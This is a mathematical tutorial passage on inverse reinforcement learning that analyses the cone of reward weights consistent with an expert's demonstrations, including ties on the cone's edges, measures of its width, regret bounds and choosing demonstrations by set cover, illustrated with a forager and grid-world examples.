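A constant reward favours no policy only if every policy collects it for the same length of time. In Brown and Niekum's grid, a run ends when the agent reaches the exit, but the agent can also wander forever. Suppose every cell gives the same reward c. From the top right corner, at γ = 0.9, the short path through the grey cell has a return of 2.71c, the expert's detour 4.10c and endless wandering 10c. If c is positive, wandering is best, and if c is negative, the short path is best. The detour is never best for nonzero c, so zero is the only constant reward in the cone of the full policy. The grid has two features and a two-dimensional polytope, so the lineality space contains only zero.

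If the final cell kept giving a reward of c forever, each of the three would get 10c and the constant would be neutral again. The dimension rule works in both cases, as long as the features include what happens after the end.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a practical problem with learning a function from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change how well it fits the data, so the constant is arbitrary, but in tasks of varying length it can determine whether ending the task looks desirable. One remedy is to extend each run with endless zero-reward steps in a final state. Many researchers instead give all tasks the same fixed length, which also makes a constant harmless.

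Fixing the length of a run isn't enough to make potential shaping neutral. Over n steps, a shaping reward adds up to v(s₀) − γⁿv(s_n), and the last term depends on where the run stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as what can change the optimal policy. It vanishes if the task never ends, or if runs always end in a state whose potential is zero. If the forager's trip ended after one move, she would earn 0 for staying by the river and −9 for moving to the grove, so the rewards that were neutral before would favour the river.

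### Ties on the edge of the cone

Weights on the edge of the forager's wedge rank the routes but don't single out the one she took. With w = (2, 1), A and B are both worth 8, C is worth 3 and D is worth 0. These weights fit her choice of B, but a planner (an algorithm that looks for the best policy under given weights) may return A. Route A would give her 4 instead of 5 if her true weights are (1, 1), and 4 instead of 9 if they are (1, 3).

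Inside the wedge this can't happen, and a similar result holds more generally. A *face* of a polytope is the set of all points that are best under some weight vector. It can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or, for weights in the lineality space, the whole polytope. The *relative interior* of a cone is the cone without its boundary, where the boundary is defined within the cone's own dimensions. For a single ray, it is everything except the starting point. Kim and colleagues prove that under any reward in the relative interior of the feasible set, the optimal occupancy measures form exactly the smallest face that contains the expert's occupancy measure.

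Suppose weights w in the relative interior tied the expert's point with a point y outside that face. The cone also contains weights u under which y is strictly worse. Because w is not on the boundary, a small step from w directly away from u stays inside the cone. But y scores higher than the expert's point after that step, which contradicts the fact that the expert's point is optimal under all weights in the cone. For the forager, stepping from (2, 1) away from (1, 1) leads to (2 + ε, 1), where A earns 8 + 4ε and B only 8 + 3ε, so (2, 1) must be on the edge of the cone.

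The result concerns occupancy measures or, with linear features, feature expectations, so policies that share these still tie inside the cone. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* gives an example from the reverse problem, where a designer adds rewards to steer another agent's behaviour. In one grid, the designer can place a bonus of at most 1 on a cell. The full bonus makes two paths worth 3 each to the agent, and the designer gains 1 or nothing depending on how the agent breaks the tie. If one obstacle is removed, each path has another with the same payoff, and no bonus makes any path uniquely best. The paper also proves that a bonus in the interior of the right region gives the designer the best possible payoff however the agent breaks ties, even if the agent misperceives the bonus by less than its distance from the region's boundary.

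The edges of the wedge matter because algorithms don't usually draw weights at random. A random draw would almost never land on an edge, but a linear program finds its optimum on the boundary of the region it searches (unless the objective is constant there). If the observer requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 and maximizes the weight on nuts, the solution is (1/4, 3/4), where B and C tie. Kim and colleagues also warn that a solver may return a degenerate reward, depending on its objective or on how it breaks ties.

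An example by Fatemi and colleagues shows that a tie can also persist however much data the observer collects. In each one-off choice, the situation s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert chooses two numbers, a₁ and a₂, each from −1 to 1. The features are a₁, a₂ and s·a₂. The expert's true weights are (1, −1, 2), so the score to maximise is a₁ − a₂ when s = 0 and a₁ + a₂ when s = 1. The expert therefore always chooses a₁ = 1, with a₂ = −1 when s = 0 and a₂ = 1 when s = 1.

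The weights (1, 0, 0) fit any number of these choices, because they count only the first dial and the expert always has it at its maximum. They put no constraint on the second dial. The expert's action is always among the optimal ones, so a test that checks only this gives an error rate of zero. But in either situation, a planner with these weights could choose an action worth 0, while the expert's is worth 2. The cone here consists of the weights with w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 and w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0, and (1, 0, 0) lies on two of its sides.

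### Is every non-constant member safe?

Brown and Niekum address degenerate members of the cone in their Proposition 1, which states that planning with weights from the cone loses nothing under the expert's true reward, as long as those weights don't give every state the same reward. This condition excludes only constant rewards, so it still allows weights on the cone's edges, and the proposition fails in their own grid.

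Suppose the expert's true weights there are −1 for white and −10 for grey, and the observer chooses −1 and −2.539. The observer's reward is not constant and lies on the edge of the cone, where w_grey = 2.539 w_white. Under the observer's weights, the detour and the short way from the top right corner both have a return of −4.10. Under the true weights, the detour's return is still −4.10, but the short way's is −10.81, so a planner that takes the short way gets 6.71 less than it would by taking the detour.

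If the planner follows Brown and Niekum's tie-breaking assumption and takes both ways equally often, the average loss from that corner is still 3.36. The assumption makes the proposition true only if the observer also uses it to interpret the expert. An expert with weights −1 and −2.539 would have taken the short way half the time, and this one never does, so the observer can discard those weights. That leaves the cone without its edges, but Brown and Niekum's theorem describes the cone with "at least" inequalities, which include the edges.

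*Value Alignment Verification*, their later paper with Schneider and Dragan, corrects this. It uses the same kind of grid and notes that a reward of zero for white cells also belongs to the cone, although a planner with that reward could wander among the white cells forever instead of following the expert's policy. Brown and colleagues conclude that membership in the cone is necessary but not sufficient for a robot's reward to be safe to optimise in place of the person's. They therefore require a strict inequality, w·v > 0, wherever one action is optimal for the person and the other is not. This excludes both the edges of the cone and the zero reward. The tester must also know which actions are truly worse, which an observer can only infer from the actions the expert uses.

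Proposition 1 becomes correct if "not constant" is replaced by "in the relative interior". By Kim and colleagues' result, a planner with such weights ends up somewhere on the smallest face that contains μ_E. The true weights are also in the cone, so they make μ_E optimal. Because μ_E is an average of the face's corners in which every corner has a positive share, it can only reach the maximum value if every corner does. Every point of the face is therefore optimal under the true weights, including the one the planner reaches.

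Rules for choosing a single reward from the cone serve largely to avoid degenerate rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the others, and Fatemi and colleagues choose the weights furthest from the planes where ties occur.

### How many dimensions remain

The smallest face containing μ_E also determines the dimension of the cone:

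dimension of the cone = number of features − dimension of the smallest face containing μ_E.

Weights that fit must give every point of the face the same value, so they are orthogonal to the face, which reduces the cone's dimension by the dimension of the face. The remaining inequalities compare μ_E with points outside the face. Weights in the cone's relative interior satisfy these strictly, and still do after a small step in any direction orthogonal to the face, so these inequalities don't reduce the dimension further.

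| What the forager does | Smallest face | Cone with two features | Cone with a constant feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes B | corner (dimension 0) | wedge (2) | wedge with a spine (3) |
| Tosses a coin between A and B | edge (1) | ray (1) | half-plane (2) |
| Takes the fifth route, (1, 1) | whole quadrilateral (2) | zero only (0) | line (1) |

In the last row, the cone equals the lineality space, so the rule for the cone becomes the earlier rule for that space. The same happens when an expert randomises between routes that aren't neighbours on the quadrilateral, such as A and C. Poorly chosen features or noise in the estimate of μ_E can also reduce the cone to the lineality space.

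In the middle row, the cone is thinner than a wedge, so the observer has learned more, namely that a berry is worth exactly two nuts. All the remaining weights tie A with B, but these ties are harmless because the forager is also indifferent between A and B.

The same loss of a dimension occurs whenever an expert demonstrates two actions, a and b, in one state. Each must be at least as good as the other, so w·(μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) = 0. Unless the two actions have the same feature expectations, the solutions form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the number of features. Brown and Niekum found that this makes an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations for teaching a learner, stop too early. The algorithm measures the learner's uncertainty by drawing random weight vectors from a cube and counting how many fall in the cone. After two equally good actions in one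 state, the count is zero and the algorithm stops, although with ten features a cone of up to nine dimensions may remain. In one of Brown and Niekum's grids, the uncertainty estimate reached zero before any demonstration had started in the upper right cell or given evidence about how red cells compare with grey ones.

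## How is the width of the cone measured?

Cones of the same dimension can have very different widths. The forager's cone is two-dimensional whichever route she takes, but it is about 117 degrees wide if she takes route A and 45 degrees wide if she takes route B. The opening angle describes the width completely when there are two features, but with three or more, a cone can be wide in one direction and thin in another, and the measures that researchers use can give very different results.

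### The share of directions that fit

The *solid angle* of a cone is the fraction of all directions in weight space that lie in it, or equivalently the chance that a randomly drawn direction fits the demonstration. The forager's wedge covers 45 of 360 degrees, so its solid angle is 1/8. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) gives a standard example, the cone of all weight vectors with no negative entry. With d features, its solid angle is 1/2^d, because fixing the sign of each weight halves the set of directions.

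With three features, a cone cuts a patch out of the surface of a sphere, and its solid angle is the patch's share of the whole surface. A simple formula gives this share when the patch is a triangle. For higher dimensions, *Solid angle measure of polyhedral cones* (2023) splits the cone into pieces for which an infinite series works. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) instead uses a probability calculation for cones that have exactly as many edges as dimensions. If every weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the direction of the weight vector is uniformly random, so the solid angle equals the probability that the vector lies in the cone. The vector lies in the cone when it is a sum of positive multiples of the edges. These multiples also follow a bell-shaped distribution, and standard software can compute the probability that they are all positive,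 well beyond three dimensions. A cone with more edges has to be split first.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, avoid such formulas by drawing random weights from a cube and computing the share that fit the demonstrations. This Monte Carlo estimate isn't quite the solid angle, because a cube extends further along its diagonals than along its axes. The forager's wedge contains the diagonal (1, 1), so it fills 7/48 of the square of weights between −1 and 1, or 14.6 percent, compared with 12.5 percent of the full angle.

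Having many features causes a much larger problem than that distortion. If thirty weights are all known to be nonnegative, the cone fills less than a billionth of the cube, and ten million draws have less than a one percent chance of landing in it at all. Brown and Niekum point out that computing the volume exactly doesn't solve this problem, since it is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They also object that a small volume doesn't guarantee a small loss when someone acts on weights from the cone, so a volume threshold that works in one environment may be useless in another.

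The solid angle is also zero for every cone with fewer dimensions than there are features, so Cakmak and Lopes's count can drop to zero too soon. For example, when the forager tosses a coin between A and B, her cone is a half-plane if the constant third feature is included. An observer who also knew that the third weight was zero would have only a ray, but both cones have solid angle zero. Measuring each cone within its own span doesn't distinguish them either, because the ray is half of its line and the half-plane is half of its plane.

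### The cones of all corners fill weight space

The solid angles of the corners' normal cones add up to the full solid angle of weight space, because the cones fill that space and overlap only along their boundaries, as *Real zeros of mixed random fewnomial systems* (2023) states for full-dimensional polytopes. The cones fill the space because every weight vector reaches its highest value over the feature-expectation polytope at some corner, and so lies in that corner's normal cone. A vector in the cones of two corners gives both the same value, which confines it to a plane through zero, and a plane has no solid angle.

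*Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026) adds that the normal cones fill the whole space only if the polyhedron is bounded. Otherwise, some weight vectors have no best point because the value grows without limit. In a decision process, either discounting or a fixed number of steps prevents this. For a fixed number of steps, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the reward totals of all policies form a convex polytope.

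| Route taken | Width of its cone | Share of directions | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 116.6° | 32.4% | 31.3% |
| B | 45° | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| C | 108.4° | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| D | 90° | 25% | 25% |

If the polytope has N corners, the solid angles of their cones sum to 1, so their average is 1/N.

This average counts every corner once, but an observer sees some corners chosen more often than others. If the direction of the forager's weights is random, she takes A 32.4 percent of the time and B only 12.5 percent. The observer should then expect to be left with a solid angle of 27.4 percent, the sum of the squared shares, rather than 25 percent. The choices that narrow the weights most are the ones that experts with random weights make least often.

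The average solid angle can also make a demonstration seem to narrow down the reward more than it does. Suppose there are ten states with four actions each, every state-action pair has its own feature, and every policy visits every state. The occupancy polytope then has 4¹⁰ corners, so the average solid angle is about one in a million. But ten of the forty dimensions belong to the lineality space, and the demonstration doesn't constrain the reward weights at all in those dimensions.

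### The narrowest round cone

A measure that does register this is the *uncertainty angle*, which Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, define with the help of round cones. A round cone consists of all vectors within some fixed angle of an axis. Among the round cones that contain the consistent cone, take the narrowest. The angle between its axis and its side is the uncertainty angle α, and the axis is the *circumcenter*. In symbols,

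α = min over ŵ of [max over w in the cone of the angle between w and ŵ],

where zero vectors don't count.

The forager's wedge has an uncertainty angle of 22.5 degrees. Its circumcenter is the line down the middle, along which a nut is worth about 1.15 berries. The ray in the coin-toss example has an uncertainty angle of 0 degrees and the half-plane has one of 90 degrees, so this measure distinguishes them. Every cone that contains a whole line, except all of weight space, has an uncertainty angle of 90 degrees, because no axis can be less than 90 degrees from both w and −w. For such cones, Besbes and colleagues work in a smaller subspace where the cone's projection has an angle below 90 degrees. They also prove that a circumcenter always exists and that it is unique if α is below 90 degrees.

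The uncertainty angle can grow while the solid angle shrinks. In the cone of nonnegative weights, the circumcenter is (1, 1, …, 1) by symmetry, so the uncertainty angle is the angle between this vector and any coordinate axis, which has cosine 1/√d. With two features, the solid angle is 1/4 and the uncertainty angle is 45 degrees. With ten, the solid angle falls to 1/1,024 and the uncertainty angle grows to 71.6 degrees. The cone then excludes almost every direction but still contains weight vectors at right angles to each other.

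The argument for using the uncertainty angle is a theorem that bounds *regret*, the value lost under the expert's true weights by acting on other weights. Besbes and colleagues consider a decision-maker who has seen an expert's past choices and now faces a new set of options. They scale the problem so that the true weight vector has length one and the feature vectors of any two options are at most one unit apart. (They minimise costs, but the geometry is the same.) If the decision-maker treats the circumcenter as the true weight vector, the regret is at most sin α when α is below 90 degrees, and at most 1 otherwise.

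The paper's proof uses a more advanced optimisation tool, but a short argument gives the same bound. Suppose the decision-maker plans with ŵ, the true weights are w, and v is the feature vector of the truly best option minus that of the chosen one. The chosen option scored at least as high under ŵ, so ŵ·v ≤ 0. The regret is w·v, and v has length at most one. If the angle θ between w and ŵ is below 90 degrees, the regret is largest when v points along the component of w perpendicular to ŵ. That component has length sin θ, so the regret is at most sin θ. If θ is 90 degrees or more, v can point along w, and the regret can reach 1. Using the circumcenter as ŵ minimises the largest possible θ.

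For the forager, the bound is sin 22.5° ≈ 0.38, compared with sin 45° ≈ 0.71 for weights on an edge of the wedge. Besbes and colleagues also show that for every angle there is a set of weights for which no rule that picks a single option can guarantee a smaller bound. Both measures of angle depend on the units of the features, so counting nuts in pairs would change them.

### What the width costs

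In the valley where the forager gave her demonstration, the width of the cone causes no loss of value, apart from the ties on its edges. Kim and colleagues judge a set of rewards inferred from imperfect demonstrators by how far the optimal policy falls short of the best possible value under the least favourable reward in the set. For the exact consistent cone, this shortfall is zero, however wide the cone is.

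Suppose the observer now has to choose a route for her in another valley, where route E yields eight berries and route F yields seven nuts. In her wedge, a nut is worth between half a berry and three berries. E is better if a nut is worth less than 8/7 of a berry and F is better if it is worth more, so her earlier choice doesn't determine which route is better for her. With weights of length one, choosing F loses the most if her true weights point along (2, 1), where the loss is 9/√5 ≈ 4.02. Choosing E loses the most along (1, 3), where the loss is 13/√10 ≈ 4.11. F is the better route under the circumcenter's weights, so the observer chooses it. The feature vectors of E and F are 10.63 units apart, so by the theorem the loss is at most 10.63 × 0.383 ≈ 4.07, slightly above the actual worst case of 4.02.

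If F yielded seventeen nuts, the worst-case regret would be zero, because F would then be better under every weight vector in the wedge. The same cone can therefore give zero worst-case regret in one valley and high worst-case regret in another, where the choice depends on an exchange rate that the old choice left open. With two features and a pair of routes whose difference points in a random direction, the choice depends on such a rate a quarter of the time.

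*Worst-case regret* over the cone is therefore the measure closest to what matters in practice. It is the smallest bound on loss that a policy in the new environment can guarantee for every weight vector in the cone. Choosing at random between routes can lower it. In the valley with seven nuts, choosing E or F with nearly equal probability gives an expected loss of at most 2.03 under any of the remaining weights, about half the worst-case loss of always taking either route.

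*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists two drawbacks of this criterion besides the caution of the policies it selects. The criterion needs a bounded set of rewards, because doubling the weights doubles the loss, and it isn't clear how the choice of bounds affects the answer. It is also hard to compute in general, because it requires maximising a convex function, which may have many separate peaks.

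The observer may also not know the new environment in advance. If it could be any environment within Besbes and colleagues' limits, the uncertainty angle again gives the guarantee. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses the dependence on the environment. Its method starts from a probability distribution over rewards and searches for the environment where the best policy's average regret is highest, which is a good place to ask for the next demonstration. Earlier methods looked for high entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, but entropy also counts uncertainty that would never change a decision.

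### Choosing one weight vector from the cone

A planner usually needs one weight vector, not a whole cone. The circumcenter is a natural choice because it minimizes the largest possible angle to the true weights, but it is hard to find. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, show that even finding the largest angle between one given vector and a cone described by inequalities is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

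The circumcenter can also be a poor choice when the decision-maker has to act many times and learns from the expert after each decision. If a round cone is cut in half through its axis, the narrowest round cone around either half is still the original one, so the circumcenter lies on the flat side, at the boundary of the weights that fit. Besbes and colleagues describe a sequence of choices in which this position leads to repeated mistakes. Each new pair of options is almost a tie under the circumcenter, which slightly favours the wrong one. The expert's correction adds an inequality that nearly coincides with the flat side, so it removes almost nothing from the cone, and the next pair can cause the same mistake. Total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their remedy is to enclose the cone in a slightly larger one with an elliptical cross-section and use the larger cone's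 axis, which moves the chosen weights away from the boundary.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the *incenter* instead, the vector whose angle to the boundary of the cone is largest. It is the axis of the widest round cone that fits inside. When the cone has an interior, they find it by solving a convex problem:

minimise the length of w, subject to w·v ≥ |v| for every difference v = μ_E − μ,

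where |v| is the length of v. For the forager the solution is about (1.71, 1.97). This points in the same direction as the circumcenter, because a flat wedge has only one middle. Its length, 2.61, is 1/sin 22.5°, so the problem also gives the width of the inner cone: the shorter the solution, the wider the cone. In the sliced round cone, the two centres come apart, and the incenter lies well inside.

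Each flat side of the cone comes from one of the expert's observed choices. The incenter therefore tolerates larger errors in the data than any other vector before it stops fitting, while the circumcenter guards against the worst case for where the true weights lie in the cone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues argue that noisy data are often the more practical concern, and their experiments suggest that the incenter may do better even when the data are consistent.

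Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. If the forager's weights must add up to one and D is the baseline, this gives weights of (2/3, 1/3), which are on the edge of her wedge, where A and B tie. They suggest adding a penalty that pushes the solution away from such ties.

The observer can also assign probabilities to the weight vectors in the cone and choose the policy with the lowest average regret. For a policy with feature expectations μ, the average regret is the average best achievable value minus w̄·μ, where w̄ is the mean weight vector, or *centroid*. The first term is the same for every policy, so the observer only has to plan with w̄.

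The answer depends on how probable the different weights are. If the forager's weights are uniformly distributed over the part of the square inside her wedge, a nut is worth 1.10 berries at the centroid, and the observer should send her along E. At the circumcenter, where a nut is worth 1.15 berries, the choice was F.

Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform distribution over a cube of rewards can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstration is observed. They replace the cube with a set that limits the value function and the *advantages*, the amounts by which actions differ in value from the best one. Within this set, the cones of all deterministic policies of the original environment have equal volume. After rescaling, the centroid for a deterministic expert gives reward 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to the other actions there. Their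 algorithm gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, one divided by the number of actions.

Planning with this centroid is optimal in the original environment, but in a new one it favours repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with the directions of the arrow actions reversed, and the resulting policy still favoured the demonstrated actions.

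The formula also assumes that every state-action pair has its own reward. For the forager, it assigns 1 to route B and 0 to the other routes. No weights on berries and nuts can reproduce this, because if A and C are both worth nothing, then berries and nuts are worth nothing, and B is too. If a landslide closed route B, she would be indifferent between the other three under this reward, but every nonzero weight vector in her wedge ranks A and C above D.

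## Which alternative policies narrow the cone, and how many are needed?

Each alternative that the forager passes over restricts the weights to a half-space. How much a comparison narrows the cone depends on which comparisons the observer has already made. Knowing only that B is at least as good as D leaves half of all directions, or 180 degrees. Also comparing B with A leaves 97.1 degrees, and adding C leaves 45. An observer who starts with A and C reaches 45 degrees after two comparisons, and comparing B with D then narrows the cone no further.

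Two half-planes whose difference vectors are θ degrees apart overlap in a wedge of 180 − θ degrees. The vectors for D and A, (3, 2) and (−1, 2), are 82.9 degrees apart, so they leave a wedge of 97.1 degrees. The vectors for A and C, (−1, 2) and (3, −1), are 135 degrees apart and leave a wedge of 45 degrees. A pair of alternatives leaves a narrow wedge if one offers more berries than B and the other offers more nuts, as A and C do. D offers less of both, so pairing it with A leaves a wider wedge.

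### Binding and redundant alternatives

An inequality is *redundant* if the others imply it, and *binding* if dropping it would enlarge the cone. Each binding inequality gives the cone one facet, or flat side. In the forager's valley, the inequalities for A and C are binding and the one for D is redundant, but adding a route can change which inequalities are binding.

Suppose a ridge path opens that yields 3.6 berries and one nut on an average day. If the forager still takes B, a nut must be worth at least 0.6 berries to her, up from 0.5 in the comparison with A. The wedge narrows to 40.6 degrees, and the comparison with A becomes redundant. A path with two berries and two nuts would change nothing, because its average yield lies inside the quadrilateral of harvests.

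An alternative outside the quadrilateral can also be redundant. Suppose the forager could give up one nut to enter an orchard and pick 4.2 berries. The harvest (4.2, −1) is a new corner of the polytope, but passing it over shows only that a nut is worth at least 0.4 berries, which the observer already knew. The alternative is redundant because its edges connect it to A and D, not to B.

Only corners that share an edge with μ_E can narrow the cone. Starting from any corner of a polytope, we can reach every other point by adding nonnegative multiples of the edges that leave that corner. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the neighbouring corners, then for any alternative μ there are numbers c₁, c₂, … ≥ 0 with

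μ_E − μ = c₁(μ_E − μ₁) + c₂(μ_E − μ₂) + …

Taking the dot product with w on both sides shows that if μ_E is at least as good as each neighbour, it is at least as good as μ. For D, the numbers are 9/5 and 8/5. Every neighbour's inequality is needed, because for each edge at μ_E some weights make exactly that edge optimal, and a small change to those weights can make the neighbour better than μ_E while every other inequality still holds. Any point on the edge other than μ_E gives the same constraint as the neighbour, since only the direction of the difference matters. For example, a coin toss between A and B gives the same half-plane as A.

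*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proves a matching result for a learner that copies actions directly. Its weights score actions instead of rewards, and it requires the demonstrated action to be strictly best. The paper also tests whether a difference vector v is redundant by minimising w·v over all weights w whose product with every other difference vector is at least 1. If the minimum is positive, the other inequalities imply w·v > 0. If w·v can fall without limit, the inequality is binding.

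To test D, the observer minimises 3w₁ + 2w₂ subject to −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The minimum is 3.4, at w = (0.6, 0.8), so D is redundant. To test A, the observer minimises −w₁ + 2w₂ while keeping the products for C and D at 1 or more. With w₂ = 0, the result decreases without limit as w₁ grows, so A is binding. Each test is one linear program, and the observer can discard redundant inequalities as they are found.

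### One changed state at a time

A similar sum shows directly why one-step comparisons can replace comparisons with every policy. Let μ^(s) be the expert's feature expectations when starting in s, and μ^(s,a) those of taking a first and then following the expert. For any policy π with occupancy measure x,

μ_E − μ(π) = Σ x(s,a) (μ^(s) − μ^(s,a)).

We can check this by writing μ^(s,a) as φ(s,a) plus the discounted feature expectations from the next state. The balance equations for x then cancel all the expert's terms except those for the starting states, which average to μ_E. The remaining features add up to μ(π). Because every x(s,a) is nonnegative, the comparison with π follows from the |S|(|A| − 1) one-step comparisons. A policy that makes many changes at once therefore doesn't narrow the cone any further than those comparisons do.

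If π differs from the expert's policy only in state s, where it takes action a, only one term of the sum remains. As long as π visits s, the comparison with π then points in the same direction as the one-step comparison, so it gives the same half-space.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves the corresponding fact about the polytope itself. It studies decision processes with several rewards, whose totals form a polytope in the same way as feature expectations. If every state can be a starting state, then for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at the two ends of any edge differ in one state. The paper also shows that the policy at a corner and the policies that differ from it in one state determine all the edges and faces of the polytope at that corner.

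The words "almost all" exclude some simple cases. Suppose the forager chooses among the same four harvests again after lunch. She now has sixteen plans for the day, and taking B twice brings home (6, 4). The edge from there towards more berries ends at (8, 0), where she takes A twice, so its endpoints differ in both choices. The plans that take A once and B once lie at its midpoint, (7, 2). They give the same half-plane as (8, 0), and the observer can still ignore every plan that changes both choices.

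*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the result to problems that average costs over an endless run instead of discounting them. Luo and Pappas assume that the process settles into a single recurring set of states under every policy. The policies at neighbouring corners of the occupancy polytope then differ in exactly one state. Randomising in that state alone can reach any point on the edge between the corners, and Luo and Pappas give a formula for the probabilities.

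The number of one-state changes is only an upper limit on the number of facets. Ten states and four actions give thirty such changes, but with two features the cone is a wedge in the plane, so it has at most two facets.

### How many comparisons does it take?

With k features, fewer than k inequalities always leave a whole line of weights that fit. Setting w·v = 0 for each inequality gives fewer equations than unknowns, so some nonzero w solves them all, and so does −w. For example, after the forager passes over D, both (2, −3) and (−2, 3) fit. With k inequalities, the cone can have a tip and contain no such line, as it does after two comparisons for the forager. With ten features, the observer therefore needs at least ten comparisons to exclude every such line.

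There is no matching upper limit once there are three features. A cone in three dimensions can be a pyramid with any number of sides, and each side needs its own inequality.

We can also count how finely a set of comparisons divides the weights. Each comparison between two policies draws a plane through zero, with the weights that prefer one policy on one side and those that prefer the other policy on the other. The planes cut weight space into cells, and within a cell every comparison comes out the same way. The planes are in *general position* if any k or fewer of their difference vectors are linearly independent. In that case, Cover's theorem gives the number of cells for n comparisons:

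number of cells = 2 · Σ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. *Random cones in high dimensions I* (2020) traces the formula to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli and notes that it holds with probability one for independent random planes.

For two features the formula gives 2n, so the forager's three comparisons make six wedges. For three features and twenty comparisons it gives 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382 cells. Twenty yes-or-no answers could form more than a million patterns, but someone with fixed weights can produce only 382 of them.

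The formula comes from adding planes one at a time. The earlier planes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one cell in two. With three features, nineteen planes make 344 cells and the twentieth splits only 38 of them, so the twentieth comparison is redundant for most cells. The average cell has just under four sides, so about sixteen of its twenty comparisons are redundant.

As with the cones of the corners, a random weight vector tends to fall in a larger-than-average cell, because larger cells cover more directions. Hug and Schneider (2015), in *Random conical tessellations*, instead study a cone picked with equal probability from all the cells. Among 382 cells, such a cone covers 0.26 percent of directions on average. If a second random vector is at an angle of θ degrees to a random weight vector w, a randomly oriented plane leaves both on the same side with probability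 1 − θ/180, so they share a cell after twenty comparisons with probability (1 − θ/180)²⁰. Averaging over all positions of the second vector shows that the cell around w covers 1.05 percent of directions on average, four times as much. Dividing the sphere by the number of cells would therefore overestimate how much twenty comparisons reveal.

In practice, comparisons are rarely in general position. In a small grid world, many actions lead to the same difference vector, so their planes coincide and form fewer cells.

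### What a partial demonstration leaves open

An observer of one run gets comparisons only for the states on its path. Brown and Niekum describe the resulting cone by keeping only the one-step inequalities for the state-action pairs in the demonstration. This cone always contains the cone for the full policy, and how much wider it is depends on where the run started.

In their six-cell grid, the run that misses the top right cell leaves a cone of 45 degrees instead of 21.5. Weights of −1 for both colours fit this run, but from the top right corner a planner using them would go left through the grey cell instead of down and around it. The same happens with any grey weight between −1 and −2.539. These weights fill 23.5 of the 45 degrees, so more than half of the directions that fit the run lead to the wrong move.

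A single state-action pair would have been enough to determine the full cone. Seeing the expert go down from the top right cell gives both inequalities that bound it. Comparing this action with going left gives 2.539 w_white ≥ w_grey. Walking into the outer wall instead wastes a step before the same detour, so the return is w_white + 0.9 × 4.10 w_white, or about 4.69 w_white, compared with 4.10 w_white for leaving at once. Going down is therefore optimal only if w_white is at most zero.

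The feature expectations of a deviation also depend on what the expert would do in cells that the run never enters. A teacher who knows the expert's policy can compute these expectations, but an observer who has only the run can't.

### Choosing demonstrations as a set-cover problem

A teacher who knows the true weights can look for the smallest set of demonstrations that leaves the same cone as the full policy. Brown and Niekum turn this into the *set cover* problem, where the task is to pick as few sets as possible from a list so that every item in a collection is in at least one of them. Here the items are the binding half-spaces of the full cone, and each possible demonstration is a set containing the half-spaces it reveals.

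The Set Cover Optimal Teaching algorithm first computes the optimal policy and the vectors μ^(s,a). It lists all the half-spaces, scales their vectors to length one, deletes duplicates and uses linear programming to remove redundant ones. It then generates candidate runs from every starting state and repeatedly picks the run that reveals the most uncovered half-spaces, until none are left. It solves the planning problem only once and never needs to estimate a volume.

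They tested it in 2018 on twenty random nine-by-nine grids, where each cell had one of eight features and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A learner inferred a reward from the chosen pairs and planned with it, and they counted the states where the learner's action was suboptimal under the true reward. They compared the results with those of Cakmak and Lopes's method, which minimises the cone's estimated volume.

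| How the pairs were chosen | Pairs | Wrong actions | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Volume minimisation, 10⁷ samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| At random from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

Volume minimisation did badly largely because it stopped too early, and the learner did better even with random pairs. The random row is therefore the fairer baseline for testing the selection rule. With about the same number of pairs, choosing them by set cover reduced wrong actions from 10.1 to 0.7 percent. The algorithm in the second row ignored redundancy, so about fifty of its 66.7 pairs added half-spaces that didn't narrow the cone.

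The greedy choice doesn't always find the smallest set. When the goal is to cover all the half-spaces, the standard guarantee is that greedy uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the largest number of half-spaces that one demonstration reveals. Brown and Niekum instead give a factor of 1 − 1/e, which applies to covering as many half-spaces as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. Bharti and colleagues note that a single state reveals at most |A| − 1 half-spaces, so with single-state demonstrations and four actions the sum is at most 1.83. They state the factor as log(|A| − 1), which is slightly too small, since with three actions it would be below one and greedy can't use fewer demonstrations than the minimum.

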